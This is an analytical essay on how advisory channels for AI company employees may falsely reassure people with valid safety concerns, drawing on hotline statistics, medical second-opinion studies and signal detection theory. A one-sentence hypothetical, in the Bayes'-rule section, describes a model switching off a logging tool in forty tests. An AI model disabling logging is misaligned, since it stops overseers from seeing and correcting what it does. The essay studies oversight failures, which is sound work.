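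Among the cases that do count, the rate cannot show how many valid allegations the investigators rejected. Let *b* be the base rate, *s* the share of valid allegations that investigators uphold, and *f* the share of invalid ones that they uphold by mistake. Then

substantiation rate = *bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*.

The investigators' own miss rate is 1 − *s*, but the organisation knows only the total on the left. Suppose investigators never uphold an invalid allegation, so *f* is zero. A substantiation rate of 44% could then mean that 44% of allegations were valid and investigators upheld them all, or that 88% were valid and they upheld half. In the second case, 44 of every 56 rejected allegations would have been valid.

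Rates varied widely between organisations, from 8% to 83% in NAVEX's data even without the top and bottom tenths. Geography probably explains little of this, since NAVEX's regional figures for 2024 put public companies between 42% and 47% in every region listed. Perhaps some organisations receive much better reports than others, or perhaps their investigators demand less proof, but we can't tell which from the rate alone.

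For example, organisations upheld only 16% of retaliation allegations in 2025, compared with 74% of those about misuse of company assets. Many people may mistake an unwelcome but fair decision for revenge. But a manager's motive is also much harder to prove than misuse of a laptop, and the organisation judging the allegation may have to pay if it is true. NAVEX recommends that boards look carefully at the gap, but they would have to review the rejected cases to learn whether the investigators were right.

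A hotline could raise its substantiation rate by giving false reassurance. If advisers talk people out of reporting anything that is hard to prove, the remaining allegations will be stronger and investigators will uphold more of them. Something like this may happen when staff raise concerns in person. Organisations upheld 60% of reports that came through routes such as open-door conversations, e-mails and letters, but only 33% of those that came by phone. One possible reason is that managers write down only the concerns that sound convincing, which would leave no record of the people they reassured.

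Many of these conversations may go uncounted. Organisations that track concerns from every source recorded a median of 2.36 reports per 100 employees in 2025, while those that track only their phone line and web form recorded 1.06. The two groups may differ in other ways, so better record-keeping may not explain the whole gap.

The number of reports may be a more useful measure than the share that investigators uphold. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* finds that companies with more internal reports had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. The finding is a correlation, and well-run companies might both receive more reports and break fewer rules. Still, it gives companies a reason not to worry if investigators uphold a smaller share of reports because advisers encourage uncertain people to report.

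A closed case also doesn't always mean that someone has reached a conclusion. Organisations closed between 15% and 25% of reports within a day in 2025, depending on the category. NAVEX warns that many of these cases are still under investigation in another department and only look closed in the hotline's records. Someone who asked for guidance and sees "closed" on the website could easily conclude that nothing was wrong.

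A published substantiation rate would therefore tell readers very little about false reassurance at an AI company. OpenAI's policy of having staff report even when unsure would make the rate even harder to interpret, because it would mix questions with accusations. A company could publish more useful figures by counting guidance questions separately, along with how many ended in reassurance and how many it left unanswered.

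### The calls at ADT

A company may discover a wrongly closed case only when it investigates something else. This happened at the American security company ADT, according to its forensic audit manager, Grant Wahlstrom, whom Soltes quotes. ADT's hotline received more than 100 allegations of fraud a year. Before 2014, nobody adequately investigated the ones that contained usable information, and the people who handled them did not talk to other departments.

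During a later investigation into the theft of company assets, Wahlstrom's team found more than seven earlier hotline calls, going back two years, that could have exposed the scheme. The delay cost ADT more than $100,000. Wahlstrom estimated that the loss might have been only $7,000 if the company had properly investigated the first call. The estimate assumes the first call contained enough information to find the thief, which is easier to believe in hindsight.

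ADT's main failure was ignoring reports, and the account does not include what anyone told the callers. But it shows the danger of considering each call alone. Seven calls about the same scheme are strong evidence, even though a single call about a suspicious transaction may seem too vague to pursue. If a different adviser had answered each caller and judged the concern minor, every answer might have seemed reasonable at the time.

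Confidential advice makes it harder to spot when several people raise the same concern. An independent expert who promises not to keep details of a question from an AI company employee protects that employee, but cannot later connect the question with a similar one from someone else. If employees at the same laboratory each ask a different expert about the same problem, every expert may dismiss it as an isolated incident.

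ADT could trace the earlier calls because it had kept a record of them and because the theft was eventually discovered. The problem behind an AI safety concern may go undetected.

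## How does informal expert advice compare with a full review of the same case?

Soltes invented the situations in the hotline messages, so no investigation could show which answers were right. Hospitals allow a better test because one doctor can advise on a patient from a short description and another can then examine the same patient.

In what doctors call a *curbside consultation*, one doctor asks another about a patient, often in a corridor or by phone, and the other answers without seeing the patient. *From Hallway Chats to Best Practice* (Gwiazdon and Stead, 2026) describes the practice as ubiquitous but finds no consensus on how to do it well. It is the closest measured equivalent of an employee at an AI company outlining a concern to an outside expert. The adviser may know the subject well but has to rely on the asker for the facts.

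Doctors who ask for informal advice seem less aware than their advisers that the adviser may have too little information. In a survey of 413 Rhode Island doctors, 80% of specialists thought that specialists received too little information in these conversations, compared with 50% of the primary care doctors who usually ask the questions (Brown University's *Primary care doctors, subspecialists disagree on value of 'curbside consults'*, 1998). David Gifford, a co-author of the survey, explained that primary care doctors may leave out details they consider unimportant.

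### Two consultations for each patient

*Prospective comparison of curbside versus formal consultations* (Burden and colleagues, 2013) checked what people left out when they asked for informal advice. The study involved 18 hospitalists (doctors who specialise in treating hospital inpatients) at Denver Health, a 500-bed public hospital. When a colleague from another department asked for advice, the hospitalist could ask questions as usual but could not look at the patient's records. The hospitalist noted the information the colleague gave and then answered.

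If the asker agreed, a second hospitalist examined the patient within a few hours, took a full history and read the records. The second hospitalist knew the question but not the first hospitalist's answer. The two then met to compare their information and advice. Askers made 50 requests over 215 study days and declined the formal consultation in three cases, which left 47 patients.

The asker's information was wrong or incomplete in 24 of the 47 cases (51%). It was wrong in 13 cases and incomplete in 16, including five where it was both. The formal consultation changed the patient's care, such as their drugs, tests or discharge, in 28 cases (60%).

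| | Accurate and complete information (23 patients) | Inaccurate or incomplete information (24 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Formal advice differed from informal advice | 7 (30%) | 19 (79%) |
| Formal consultation changed management | 6 (26%) | 22 (92%) |
| The change was major | 0 | 10 (42%) |

Patients' care sometimes changed because the second doctor found a problem the asker hadn't raised. One asker wanted to know when to repeat a chest X-ray for a patient with low oxygen. The patient had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and carried a bacterium resistant to several drugs. The formal consultation led to different antibiotics. The first doctor's advice about the X-ray may have been sound, but it would have left the asker unaware of a much more serious problem.

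The study does not give a miss rate, because Burden and colleagues counted changes in both directions together. In an interview with Today's Hospitalist, *Consulting curbside?* (2013), Burden described a man with a very high count of platelets, the blood cells that help clotting. The first doctors suspected a blood disorder, but the formal consultation found a recent stab wound and a lung infection that explained the count. The informal advice was too alarming about the blood, but it also missed the infection.

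Burden saw a clearer case of false reassurance about a year before the study. Psychiatrists had asked a colleague about a patient's raised platelets, and the colleague put them down to a lack of iron. A few days later they asked Burden whether the patient's continuing abdominal pain called for a scan. Burden examined the patient and found that a blood culture had grown bacteria, and a scan then showed a perforated appendix. The previous medical team had dismissed the culture result as probable contamination, which may be why the psychiatrists didn't mention it to the colleague. If they had, the colleague would not have given the false reassurance.

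### How much to blame on missing information

The patients with good information are a rough comparison group. The second doctor's advice differed for 30% of them, so some disagreement probably comes from differences between doctors rather than missing facts. The rise from 30% to 79% is therefore a better guide to the effect of faulty information than the 79% alone.

Even that rise may be too large. The two hospitalists already knew whether their advice differed when they judged whether the information was faulty, so a disagreement gave them a reason to look for a missing fact that would explain it. An independent doctor with more than 35 years of experience agreed that management had changed in 24 of the 28 cases, but did not separately judge whether the information was faulty. No one followed the patients to find out whether the new advice helped them.

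The sample was also small, at 47 patients, so the true share of major changes could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 35%. There were no major changes among the 23 patients with good information, which is encouraging, but a group that size would have none about 9% of the time even if the true rate were one in ten.

Burden and colleagues found no way to predict which accounts would be faulty. Senior doctors did no better than trainees, and accounts were no more reliable when the hospitalist asked more questions. Questions may still help, but hospitalists may ask more of them when a case already sounds confusing, which would hide any benefit. They also asked fewer than three questions in only eight cases, and the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect of either seniority or questioning.

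It is less clear whether advisers could tell that something was missing. The paper reports no link between faulty information and the hospitalist's view that the patient needed a formal consultation. Yet the doctors judged the informal consultation insufficient in 18 cases, and 16 of those involved faulty information. The most likely explanation is that they made this second judgement after comparing notes, when the gaps were obvious.

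The Denver percentages may be unusual. Several surgical departments already had mandatory formal consultations, so 21 of the 47 requests came from psychiatry, often about problems far outside psychiatry. An engineer at an AI company should know the system in question better than a psychiatrist knows heart disease, but may still not know which details matter to a safety expert.

Remote advice can work better when the adviser questions the person with the problem directly. According to the American Medical Association's *Telehealth, in-person diagnoses match up nearly 90% of the time*, diagnoses made over video matched those from a later in-person visit in 88% of cases for specialists and 81% for primary care clinicians. Agreement on a diagnosis is a weaker test than agreement on treatment, and patients with puzzling symptoms may not have used video. Still, the results suggest that hearing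 about a problem second-hand may hinder an adviser more than distance does.

A full review is not always a realistic option. Burden stopped giving curbside advice, but called it "better than nothing" in rural areas that lack specialists. An employee who cannot show company documents to anyone outside may similarly have to choose between an expert's partial view and no outside view.

### When a second opinion counts as evidence of an error

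In Denver, it was reasonable to trust the formal consultation more because the second doctor had more facts. But research on second opinions often compares doctors who have seen much the same evidence. When they disagree, at least one may be wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

Suppose two doctors each answer a yes-or-no question about the same patients, each is wrong 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in 18% of cases (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), and the second doctor will be wrong in half of these. In another 1% of cases both will be wrong, and the study will record an agreement. If the doctors share the same training and blind spots, they will disagree less often and be wrong together more often. In the extreme case they never disagree, although both are still wrong 10% of the time.

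A disagreement between two doctors is evidence of false reassurance only if the first doctor wrongly saw no need to act. A headline figure for "changed diagnoses" usually includes many other kinds of disagreement.

### Who gets a second opinion

Many studies of second opinions cover patients who requested them. *Patient-initiated second medical consultations* (Greenfield, Shmueli and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 such studies. In a national American programme, the second doctor confirmed the diagnosis for 57% of patients, clarified it for 17% and changed it for 15%. None of the 33 studies hid from the outcome assessors which patients had sought a second opinion.

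Patients in second-opinion studies often doubted the first opinion or wanted a different one. At one neurology clinic, 59% hoped for a new diagnosis or treatment. People who believed a mistaken reassurance had little reason to ask again, so these studies leave out most of the people harmed by false reassurance.

The largest figures also need careful reading. Greenfield and colleagues' abstract states that differences of opinion could have a major effect on outcomes in "up to 58% of cases". The 58% is 53 of the 91 disagreements in one lung cancer study. *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* (Jahanzeb, 2026) reports the same 53 cases as 28% of the study's 188 patients.

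In Jahanzeb's review of 60 publications on cancer, estimates of how often a case review changed the diagnosis, treatment or prognosis were as high as 69%. The estimates may vary partly because of who asks for the case review. In a study of 684 men with prostate cancer, the diagnosis changed in 41% of cases when a urologist requested the review and 25% when the patient did. Urologists may be better at recognising a doubtful diagnosis, or may send only the hardest cases. Some disagreements may never reach the patient. Dutch cancer specialists told interviewers that they avoided mentioning minor ones to protect their relationships with the referring doctors.

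*Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (2017), a Mayo Clinic study of referrals from primary care, compared the diagnoses of 286 patients on referral with their final diagnoses. The two were the same for 12% of patients, the final diagnosis was more precise for 66%, and it was distinctly different for 21%. The sample consisted of all patients whom nurse practitioners and physician assistants referred over two years, plus a matching group.

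A diagnosis on a referral is often a working guess by someone who knows they need help, so Mayo Clinic went too far in presenting the study as a measure of "the extent of diagnostic error". The 21% figure also doesn't measure how often the specialist's diagnosis was more serious, and the study treated the final diagnosis as correct. Whatever mistakes the primary care staff made, they referred every one of these patients, so they did not tell any of them that there was no need to act.

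Second opinions within the same specialty may change less. Earlier studies of general internal medicine found a new diagnosis for only about 10% of patients, according to *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine*.

How cases are selected matters just as much for scans. *Second image interpretations change patient management* (Yee, 2018) reports a meta-analysis by Rosenkrantz and colleagues in which 12,676 second readings changed the patient's management in 18.6% of cases. But hospitals often request a second reading because a scan is difficult or the patient is very ill. Lijnen, Vierling and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical impact of routine second‑opinion reading of [¹⁸F]FDG‑PET/CT*, studied two Dutch hospitals that re-read the scans of all bladder cancer patients who arrived with one from elsewhere. The second reading changed the recommended treatment for only 3.7% of 600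 patients.

Some of the difference may reflect better scanners and more experienced readers. At the larger Dutch hospital, clinically important disagreements fell from 8.4% in 2015–2020 to 3.3% in 2021–2024. Rates based on cases that someone chose for review still usually overstate how often first opinions change.

### Which way second opinions go

The studies that report the direction of change found changes both ways. Yee's *Second opinions change half of breast imaging results* describes a study by Coffey and colleagues of women who sent their scans to a cancer centre for a second reading. Two other papers concern low-grade dysplasia, an early precancerous change that can develop in the lining of the gullet. *Impact of expert center endoscopic assessment of confirmed low grade dysplasia* summarises earlier studies of diagnoses by community pathologists. *Long-term outcomes of surveillance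 or endoscopic therapy for low-grade dysplastic Barrett's* covers patients already referred to an expert centre.

| Cases reviewed | Second opinion more serious | Second opinion less serious |
|---|---|---|
| Routine second readings of 600 bladder cancer scans | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Breast lesions first judged benign or probably benign | 39% | Not applicable |
| Breast lesions first judged suspicious | Not applicable | 25% |
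| Low-grade dysplasia, community diagnoses | Not given | 73–85% |
| Low-grade dysplasia, patients referred to an expert centre | 20% | 6.7% |

Experts looking at the same precancerous condition mostly reassured one group of patients and more often raised concern about another. Some doubtful diagnoses are probably filtered out before patients reach an expert centre. So whether experts tend to reassure or raise concern depends on which cases they receive.

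Second readings of trauma scans mostly find more injuries. *Discrepancies between community interpretations and emergency radiology re-interpretation of imaging exams* (Crone, VanZant and colleagues, 2025) compared the original reports on 301 scans with new readings at a major trauma centre. The new reading changed management for 26 scans (8.6%), commonly because of damage to the bowel or another organ. One original report did not mention signs of a bowel injury, and surgeons later removed 30 centimetres of dead bowel. These patients were hurt badly enough for another hospital to transfer them, so the rate should be lower among people with minor injuries.

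A second opinion can also treat a case as more serious than it is. In an American survey of men with prostate cancer covered by Jahanzeb, urologists recommended surgery to 71% of the men at the first opinion and 91% at the second, including some with low-risk disease. Surgery may have been right for many of them, but the rise alone doesn't show that the first urologists were too relaxed.

### Which opinion was right

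The dysplasia studies have unusually good evidence on accuracy because researchers followed the patients. Fewer than 1% of patients a year developed advanced precancerous changes or cancer after experts downgraded their diagnosis, compared with 9% to 13% a year after experts confirmed it. Most of the experts' reassurance was therefore justified, although a few of the reassured patients still became seriously ill.

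For breast scans, biopsies settled many of the disagreements. The first readers had missed eight of the 23 cancers that doctors found, or 35%. They had classed 80 lesions as benign or probably benign. If all eight missed cancers were among those 80, the false omission rate was about 10%.

The second readers also raised false alarms. Surgeons biopsied 28 lesions that the first reader had not recommended for biopsy. If all eight missed cancers were among these, the other 20 biopsies found no cancer. Most of the extra warnings would then have been mistaken, but a roughly 29% chance of cancer is easily high enough to justify a biopsy. The 35% does not apply to breast scans in general, because the women in this study had sought a second opinion and Coffey and colleagues excluded 98 cases, mostly for lack of follow-up.

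The Dutch team could check 25 of its 33 important disagreements against tissue samples or later scans and symptoms, and the evidence supported the second reading in 20 of those 25. In Rosenkrantz's meta-analysis, the second reading was right in 90.5% of the scans on which readers differed. Second readers are usually right when they disagree, but treating every disagreement as the first doctor's mistake would exaggerate the error rate. Checking only the disagreements also misses any illness that both readers overlooked.

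Some researchers assume that the second doctor is right. *The value of a specialized second-opinion pathological diagnosis* found major disagreement in 43% of cases of mouth and jaw disease and treated the specialist's diagnosis as definitive. The specialists were probably right more often, but the study cannot show how much more often. By contrast, *Changes in multidisciplinary team decisions* cites a review of about 6,000 cases from several organ systems in which a second pathologist changed only 1.4% of diagnoses.

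The College of American Pathologists' *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction* (2026) puts error rates between 0.1% and 10%, depending on which cases laboratories review and how they review them. Its main recommendation is that laboratories should have procedures for reviewing cases. This recommendation is based on 52 studies, 40 of them retrospective, according to the methods supplement by Dintzis, Raab and colleagues (2026). Under the guideline, the second reviewer should ideally be independent and at least as expert as the first.

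A second expert can be much more likely to disagree with the first when they haven't seen the first opinion. A review of scan readings cited by Crone and colleagues found major disagreements in 2% of cases when the second reader could see the first report and 12% when the reader could not. The studies reviewed may have differed in other ways, but a reader who knows the first answer may be reluctant to contradict it. An AI company employee who asks a second expert might therefore do better not to mention what the first one said.

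But if both experts hear the same incomplete account, they can make the same mistake even if their judgements are fully independent. In Burden's example of the perforated appendix, a third doctor who heard only about the raised platelets might also have blamed them on a lack of iron.

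## How do rarity and missing information shape the errors?

Suppose 200 people bring concerns to an advisory channel in a year, and 10 of the concerns are valid. The adviser catches 60% of the valid concerns and correctly reassures 90% of the other people.

| | Adviser reassures | Adviser says to act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| **Not valid** | 171 | 19 | 190 |
| **Total** | 175 | 25 | 200 |

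The adviser reassures 175 people and is wrong about 4 of them, a false omission rate of only 2.3%. But those 4 people brought 40% of the valid concerns. The channel missed all of these, yet it could truthfully advertise that nearly 98% of its reassurances were right. For the same reason, the 97% safety figure that Huibers and colleagues found for all medical callers makes performance look better than it is.

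Overall accuracy is even more misleading. This adviser answers 177 of the 200 askers correctly, or 88.5%. Someone who told every asker not to worry would be right 95% of the time but would miss every real problem.

The asker also learns less from the answer than they might think. Before the conversation, their concern had a 5% chance of being valid. A reassuring answer lowers that chance to 2.3%, and a warning raises it to 24%. Most warnings are false alarms, even though the adviser wrongly warns only one in ten people with unfounded concerns.

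These chances depend heavily on the base rate. Suppose the adviser stays equally skilled while valid concerns become rarer or more common:

| Base rate | Miss rate | Reassurances that are wrong | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 0.4% | 6% |
| 5% | 40% | 2.3% | 24% |
| 20% | 40% | 10% | 60% |
| 50% | 40% | 31% | 86% |

A low false omission rate may therefore mean that the adviser is good, or only that the channel hears few valid concerns.

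### How low a chance justifies reassurance

Whether 2.3% is low enough depends on how much harm each error does. Reassurance is the better choice only when the chance that the concern is valid is below *F* / (*F* + *M*), where *M* is the harm of a false reassurance and *F* is the harm of a false alarm. The rule still holds if correct answers also do some harm, as long as *M* is how much worse a false reassurance is than a correct warning, and *F* is how much worse a false alarm is than a correct reassurance.

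Pauker and Kassirer introduced this kind of threshold to medicine in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* Doctors may treat a patient for malaria even when it is not very probable, but want to be almost certain of lung cancer before starting chemotherapy, as *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains. A doctor's threshold also implies how bad they think each error is. In an example from *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, a doctor who treats patients once their risk reaches 5% must think that leaving the disease untreated is 19 times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily.

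If a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, the adviser should tell people to act when their chance of a real problem is above 1/51, or about 2%. The people it reassured have a 2.3% chance, slightly above that threshold. Their 4 misses do as much harm as 200 false alarms, whereas telling all 175 of them to act would have caused only 171. On these assumptions, the channel would do less harm if it told everyone to act. If a miss were 40 times as harmful, the adviser would be worth having. Nobody seems to have measured these harms for concerns at AI companies, and a modest change in the guess can decide whether a channel appears to do good or harm.

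The calculation also assumes that later false alarms do no more harm than the first. This assumption would fail if investigators had too many reports to read. NHS 111 would create the same problem if it relied on its cautious call handlers alone.

*M* depends on whether a warning would do any good. If the company would ignore half of all valid reports, *M* might fall by half, and the threshold would rise to nearly 4%. The threshold also depends on whose harm the adviser counts. An employee may lose their career over a report, even a correct one, while most of the harm from a miss may fall on the public. An adviser who considers only the asker's interests will reassure more often than the public would want.

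People can act on a concern without filing a formal report. In medicine, for example, acting may mean referring a patient to a higher level of care. Asking a second expert to read the documents imposes a much smaller burden than a mistaken complaint to a regulator, so a smaller chance of a problem is enough to justify it. If the burden were a tenth as large, the threshold would fall from 2% to 0.2%.

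### Ability and threshold

An adviser may miss many valid concerns because they can't tell them from invalid ones, or because they warn only when a concern seems very serious. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It assumes that the adviser forms an impression of how serious each concern is. Valid concerns seem more serious on average, but some invalid ones seem more serious than some valid ones. The adviser warns the asker whenever the impression passes a threshold, called the *criterion*.

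The ability to discriminate, written *d′* ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average valid concern and the average invalid one, measured in standard deviations. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, give the usual formula, which here becomes

*d′* = *z*(share of valid concerns that draw a warning) − *z*(share of invalid concerns that draw a warning),

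where *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve. The adviser in the example warns 60% of people with valid concerns and 10% of the others, so *d′* is 0.25 − (−1.28), or 1.53. A *d′* of zero would mean that the adviser was guessing.

With the same *d′*, the adviser could catch 90% of valid concerns by lowering the threshold, but would then wrongly warn 40% of the other askers. That would be a good trade if a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm:

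| Policy | Valid concerns caught | False alarms | Total cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 6 of 10 | 19 | 219 |
| Lower threshold, same ability | 9 of 10 | 76 | 126 |
| Tell everyone to act | 10 of 10 | 190 | 190 |
| Reassure everyone | 0 of 10 | 0 | 500 |

The original adviser's judgement was good enough to be useful, but a badly set threshold made the advice worse than telling everyone to act.

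### When the asker leaves out details

Missing information makes it harder for an adviser to tell valid concerns from invalid ones. Suppose confidentiality rules withhold enough detail to halve *d′*. An adviser who still wrongly warns 10% of people with invalid concerns will now catch 3 of the 10 valid concerns instead of 6. To catch 9, the adviser would have to warn roughly 70% of people with invalid concerns. The total cost would be 182, hardly better than telling everyone to act.

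Bayes' rule explains why vague accounts so often get the answer "probably fine". If 5% of concerns are valid, the adviser starts with odds of 1 to 19 that a given concern is valid. They multiply those odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the concern is valid than if it isn't. For example, an engineer might explain that a model switched off a logging tool in forty separate tests. If that account is ten times as likely to come from someone with a valid concern as from someone without one, the odds become 10 to 19, or a 34% chance.

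Suppose the engineer can mention only "a monitoring problem", and the likelihood ratio is 1.5. The chance that the concern is valid is then 7%. If the account contains nothing that separates valid concerns from invalid ones, the chance stays at 5%. "Probably fine" would be an honest summary in both cases, but both chances are well above the 2% threshold.

Advisers err when they treat a lack of alarming evidence as reassuring evidence. To lower the chance that a concern is valid from 5% to 2%, an adviser needs a fact that is at least 2.6 times as common among invalid concerns as among valid ones. Learning that the right people had already reviewed the problem might be enough. Without such a fact, the adviser is only repeating the base rate. In Burden's study of informal medical consultations, about half of the askers gave wrong or incomplete information, which suggests that advisers may often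 lack such a fact.

Missing details may also be evidence that a concern is valid. An employee under a confidentiality agreement may be free to describe the harmless parts of an incident but not the part that worries them. If people with valid concerns withhold details more often than people with unfounded ones, the adviser should treat "I can't discuss that" as a reason for more concern.

### Do people miss rare problems more often?

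In the example, the adviser misses 40% of valid concerns however rare they are. Real people may miss a larger share as valid concerns become rarer. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search for targets in images somewhat like airport X-rays. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*.

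Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that many of these misses happened because people pressed "no" out of habit after a long run of empty images and noticed the target a moment too late. Twenty young adults searched for tools among other objects, and half of them could press a key to correct their previous answer.

| Images containing a tool | Misses without corrections | Misses with corrections |
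|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity does not affect errors when people can correct them. That conclusion was too strong, because misses still rose from 4% to 10% when targets were rare, and a study of ten people is too small to show that such a rise is due to chance. In 2009, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe reported that people frequently missed some kinds of rare targets even when they could change their answers. Still, an adviser who spends an hour on a question is unlikely to reassure the asker by reflex, so the largest laboratory figures probably overstate the danger in that case.

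Professionals also miss rare targets. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancers at about 1% of all cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 scans in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that their practice had missed in the clinic.

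Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. The laboratory readers knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. The radiologists wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy scans in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, which implies a *d′* of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. They may therefore have been better at telling cancers from healthy scans in the laboratory, as well as more willing to flag a scan.

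Across many experiments, however, rarity mainly changes people's threshold for reporting a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds moved by an average of 1.8 standard deviations towards answering "nothing there", a very large shift. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change significantly.

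The true shift may be smaller, though its direction is hard to doubt. Studies with fewer participants tended to report larger effects, which can happen when weak results go unpublished, but Caruso and colleagues think real differences between studies are a more likely reason. They also lacked usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons.

Most of these experiments used targets that appeared in 2% to 5% of images. People may miss even rarer targets much more often. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A particular kind of AI failure could easily be that rare in an expert's experience.

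Feedback makes the prevalence effect stronger. Lyu and colleagues asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals to pick out abnormal blood cells, then cut the share of abnormal cells from 50% to 20%. When participants learned after each answer whether they were right, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal, though the professionals changed less. Without feedback, neither group changed significantly. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, found the same pattern when hundreds of people judged pictures of skin lesions online.

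One explanation is that people try to balance their misses and false alarms. When targets are rare, most of the mistakes they hear about are false alarms, so they raise fewer alarms. Lyu and colleagues describe earlier experiments showing that people who already know targets are rare can become more reluctant to raise alarms even without feedback. Experts who advise AI staff may get little feedback, but most will expect serious problems to be rare.

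Raising the threshold for rare problems makes sense if the goal is to be right as often as possible. In the example of 200 concerns, an adviser who aimed to make the fewest mistakes would catch only about one of the 10 valid concerns. The prevalence effect does harm when a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

Automated advisers can have the same weakness. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor (2025) trained a very small neural network to sort numbers into two categories. When one category was rare, the network recognised almost all of the common items but only 61% of the rare ones. Results from such a small network are weak evidence about current chatbots, but training any system only for accuracy encourages it to favour the common answer. Developers can counter this by giving missed rare cases more weight during training.

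The effect is hard to remove in people. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in an earlier series of experiments, including slower answers and searching in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. They also produced more false alarms, as a lower threshold for reporting a target would.

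### Evidence that rarity can make people more cautious

Sometimes rarity has the opposite effect. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) asked people to play members of an ethics board and judge 240 research proposals. After 96 proposals, the researchers made unethical ones rarer for some participants. Those participants then rejected ambiguous proposals more often than they had at the start. In related experiments with coloured dots, the effect persisted even when the researchers warned participants about the change or paid them to stay consistent.

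Advising on a workplace concern is more like judging a written proposal than searching an X-ray, so an adviser who hears mostly trivial worries might start to treat minor ones as serious. But this effect seems less dependable than the prevalence effect. Albrecht and Spektor cite later research in which it shrank or disappeared when participants saw a wider range of examples, and other research that found it in judgements of women's body size but not men's.

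The evidence does not show which effect would be stronger in an AI advisory channel. Participants in these experiments made hundreds of quick decisions, while an expert adviser may answer a few long questions a month. Misses seem more likely to increase if advisers expect serious problems to be rare and hear mainly about their false alarms.

### Adding up weak reports

Advisers waste evidence if they judge each concern separately when several people have noticed the same problem. Suppose the odds that the problem is real start at 1 to 19, and each report is three times as likely if the problem is real as if it isn't. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by three.

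| Independent reports | Odds that the problem is real | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One | 3 to 19 | 14% |
| Two | 9 to 19 | 32% |
| Three | 27 to 19 | 59% |

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, one report is enough to justify action. But if a miss is only four times as bad, the chance of a real problem must reach 20% before action is justified. Three advisers who each heard one report would then all reassure the person asking, and each would be right given the evidence they had. An adviser who heard all three reports would see a 59% chance of a real problem. ADT's investigators were in a similar position when they found more than seven old hotline calls about the same theft scheme.

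Multiplying the odds this way is valid only if the reports are independent, and colleagues' reports often aren't. Teammates see the same graphs, attend the same meetings and discuss their worries. If one engineer misread a graph and convinced two others, their three reports provide no more evidence than one, and the chance is still 14%. If the second and third reports each multiply the odds by 1.5, the chance is 26%. An adviser can ask how each person learned of the problem, but may find it hard to compare the answers without revealing who else has asked.

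The number of people who stayed silent matters too. Suppose 15% of the employees who see the evidence would report a real problem and 5% would report a harmless one, which again makes each report three times as likely if the problem is real. If 10 people saw the evidence and 3 reported it, the chance of a real problem is 39%. If 40 people saw it and 3 reported it, the chance is 2%, because a real problem would produce about 6 reports on average.

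Silence is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong when people are afraid to speak. If fear of retaliation cut both reporting rates to a tenth of those figures, 3 reports from 40 witnesses would imply a 49% chance of a real problem. An adviser should therefore take a few similar reports much more seriously when they come from a company whose staff rarely dare to report.

### Why the base rate is usually unknown

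All these calculations start from a base rate that a real channel probably doesn't know. To measure it, someone would have to review the concerns the adviser dismissed as well as those that led to a warning.

The channel's own records are not enough to determine the false omission rate, the share of reassurances that are wrong. In the original example, the records would show 25 warnings and 175 reassurances. If 25 of the 200 concerns were valid and the adviser caught only 30% of them, while still correctly reassuring 90% of the other askers, the records would again show about 25 warnings and 175 reassurances. But 17 or 18 of those reassurances would be wrong, so the false omission rate would be 10% instead of 2.3%.

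Borrowing a base rate from elsewhere is risky because people choose whether to consult the channel. Most odd behaviour by an AI model may be harmless, but employees don't ask an outside expert about all of it. Those who do ask may already have ruled out the innocent explanations, which would raise the channel's base rate. But people who are sure that something is wrong may go straight to a regulator, leaving the channel with weaker concerns. A channel that encourages people to ask about small worries will also have a lower base rate, even if the company is no safer.

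Advisers may guess the base rate from their own answers. Lyu and colleagues point out that people without feedback have little other evidence, and that someone who keeps answering "no" could conclude either that targets are rare or that they are answering "no" too often. An adviser who has reassured 175 of 200 askers and heard nothing more cannot tell which conclusion is right.

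## What pulls advisers towards reassurance or towards alarm?

An adviser's threshold for telling someone to act should depend on how much harm false reassurance and false alarms each do. In practice, it may also depend on how much each mistake harms the adviser, who may work for the organisation concerned and may never find out that their reassurance was wrong.

### Working for the organisation

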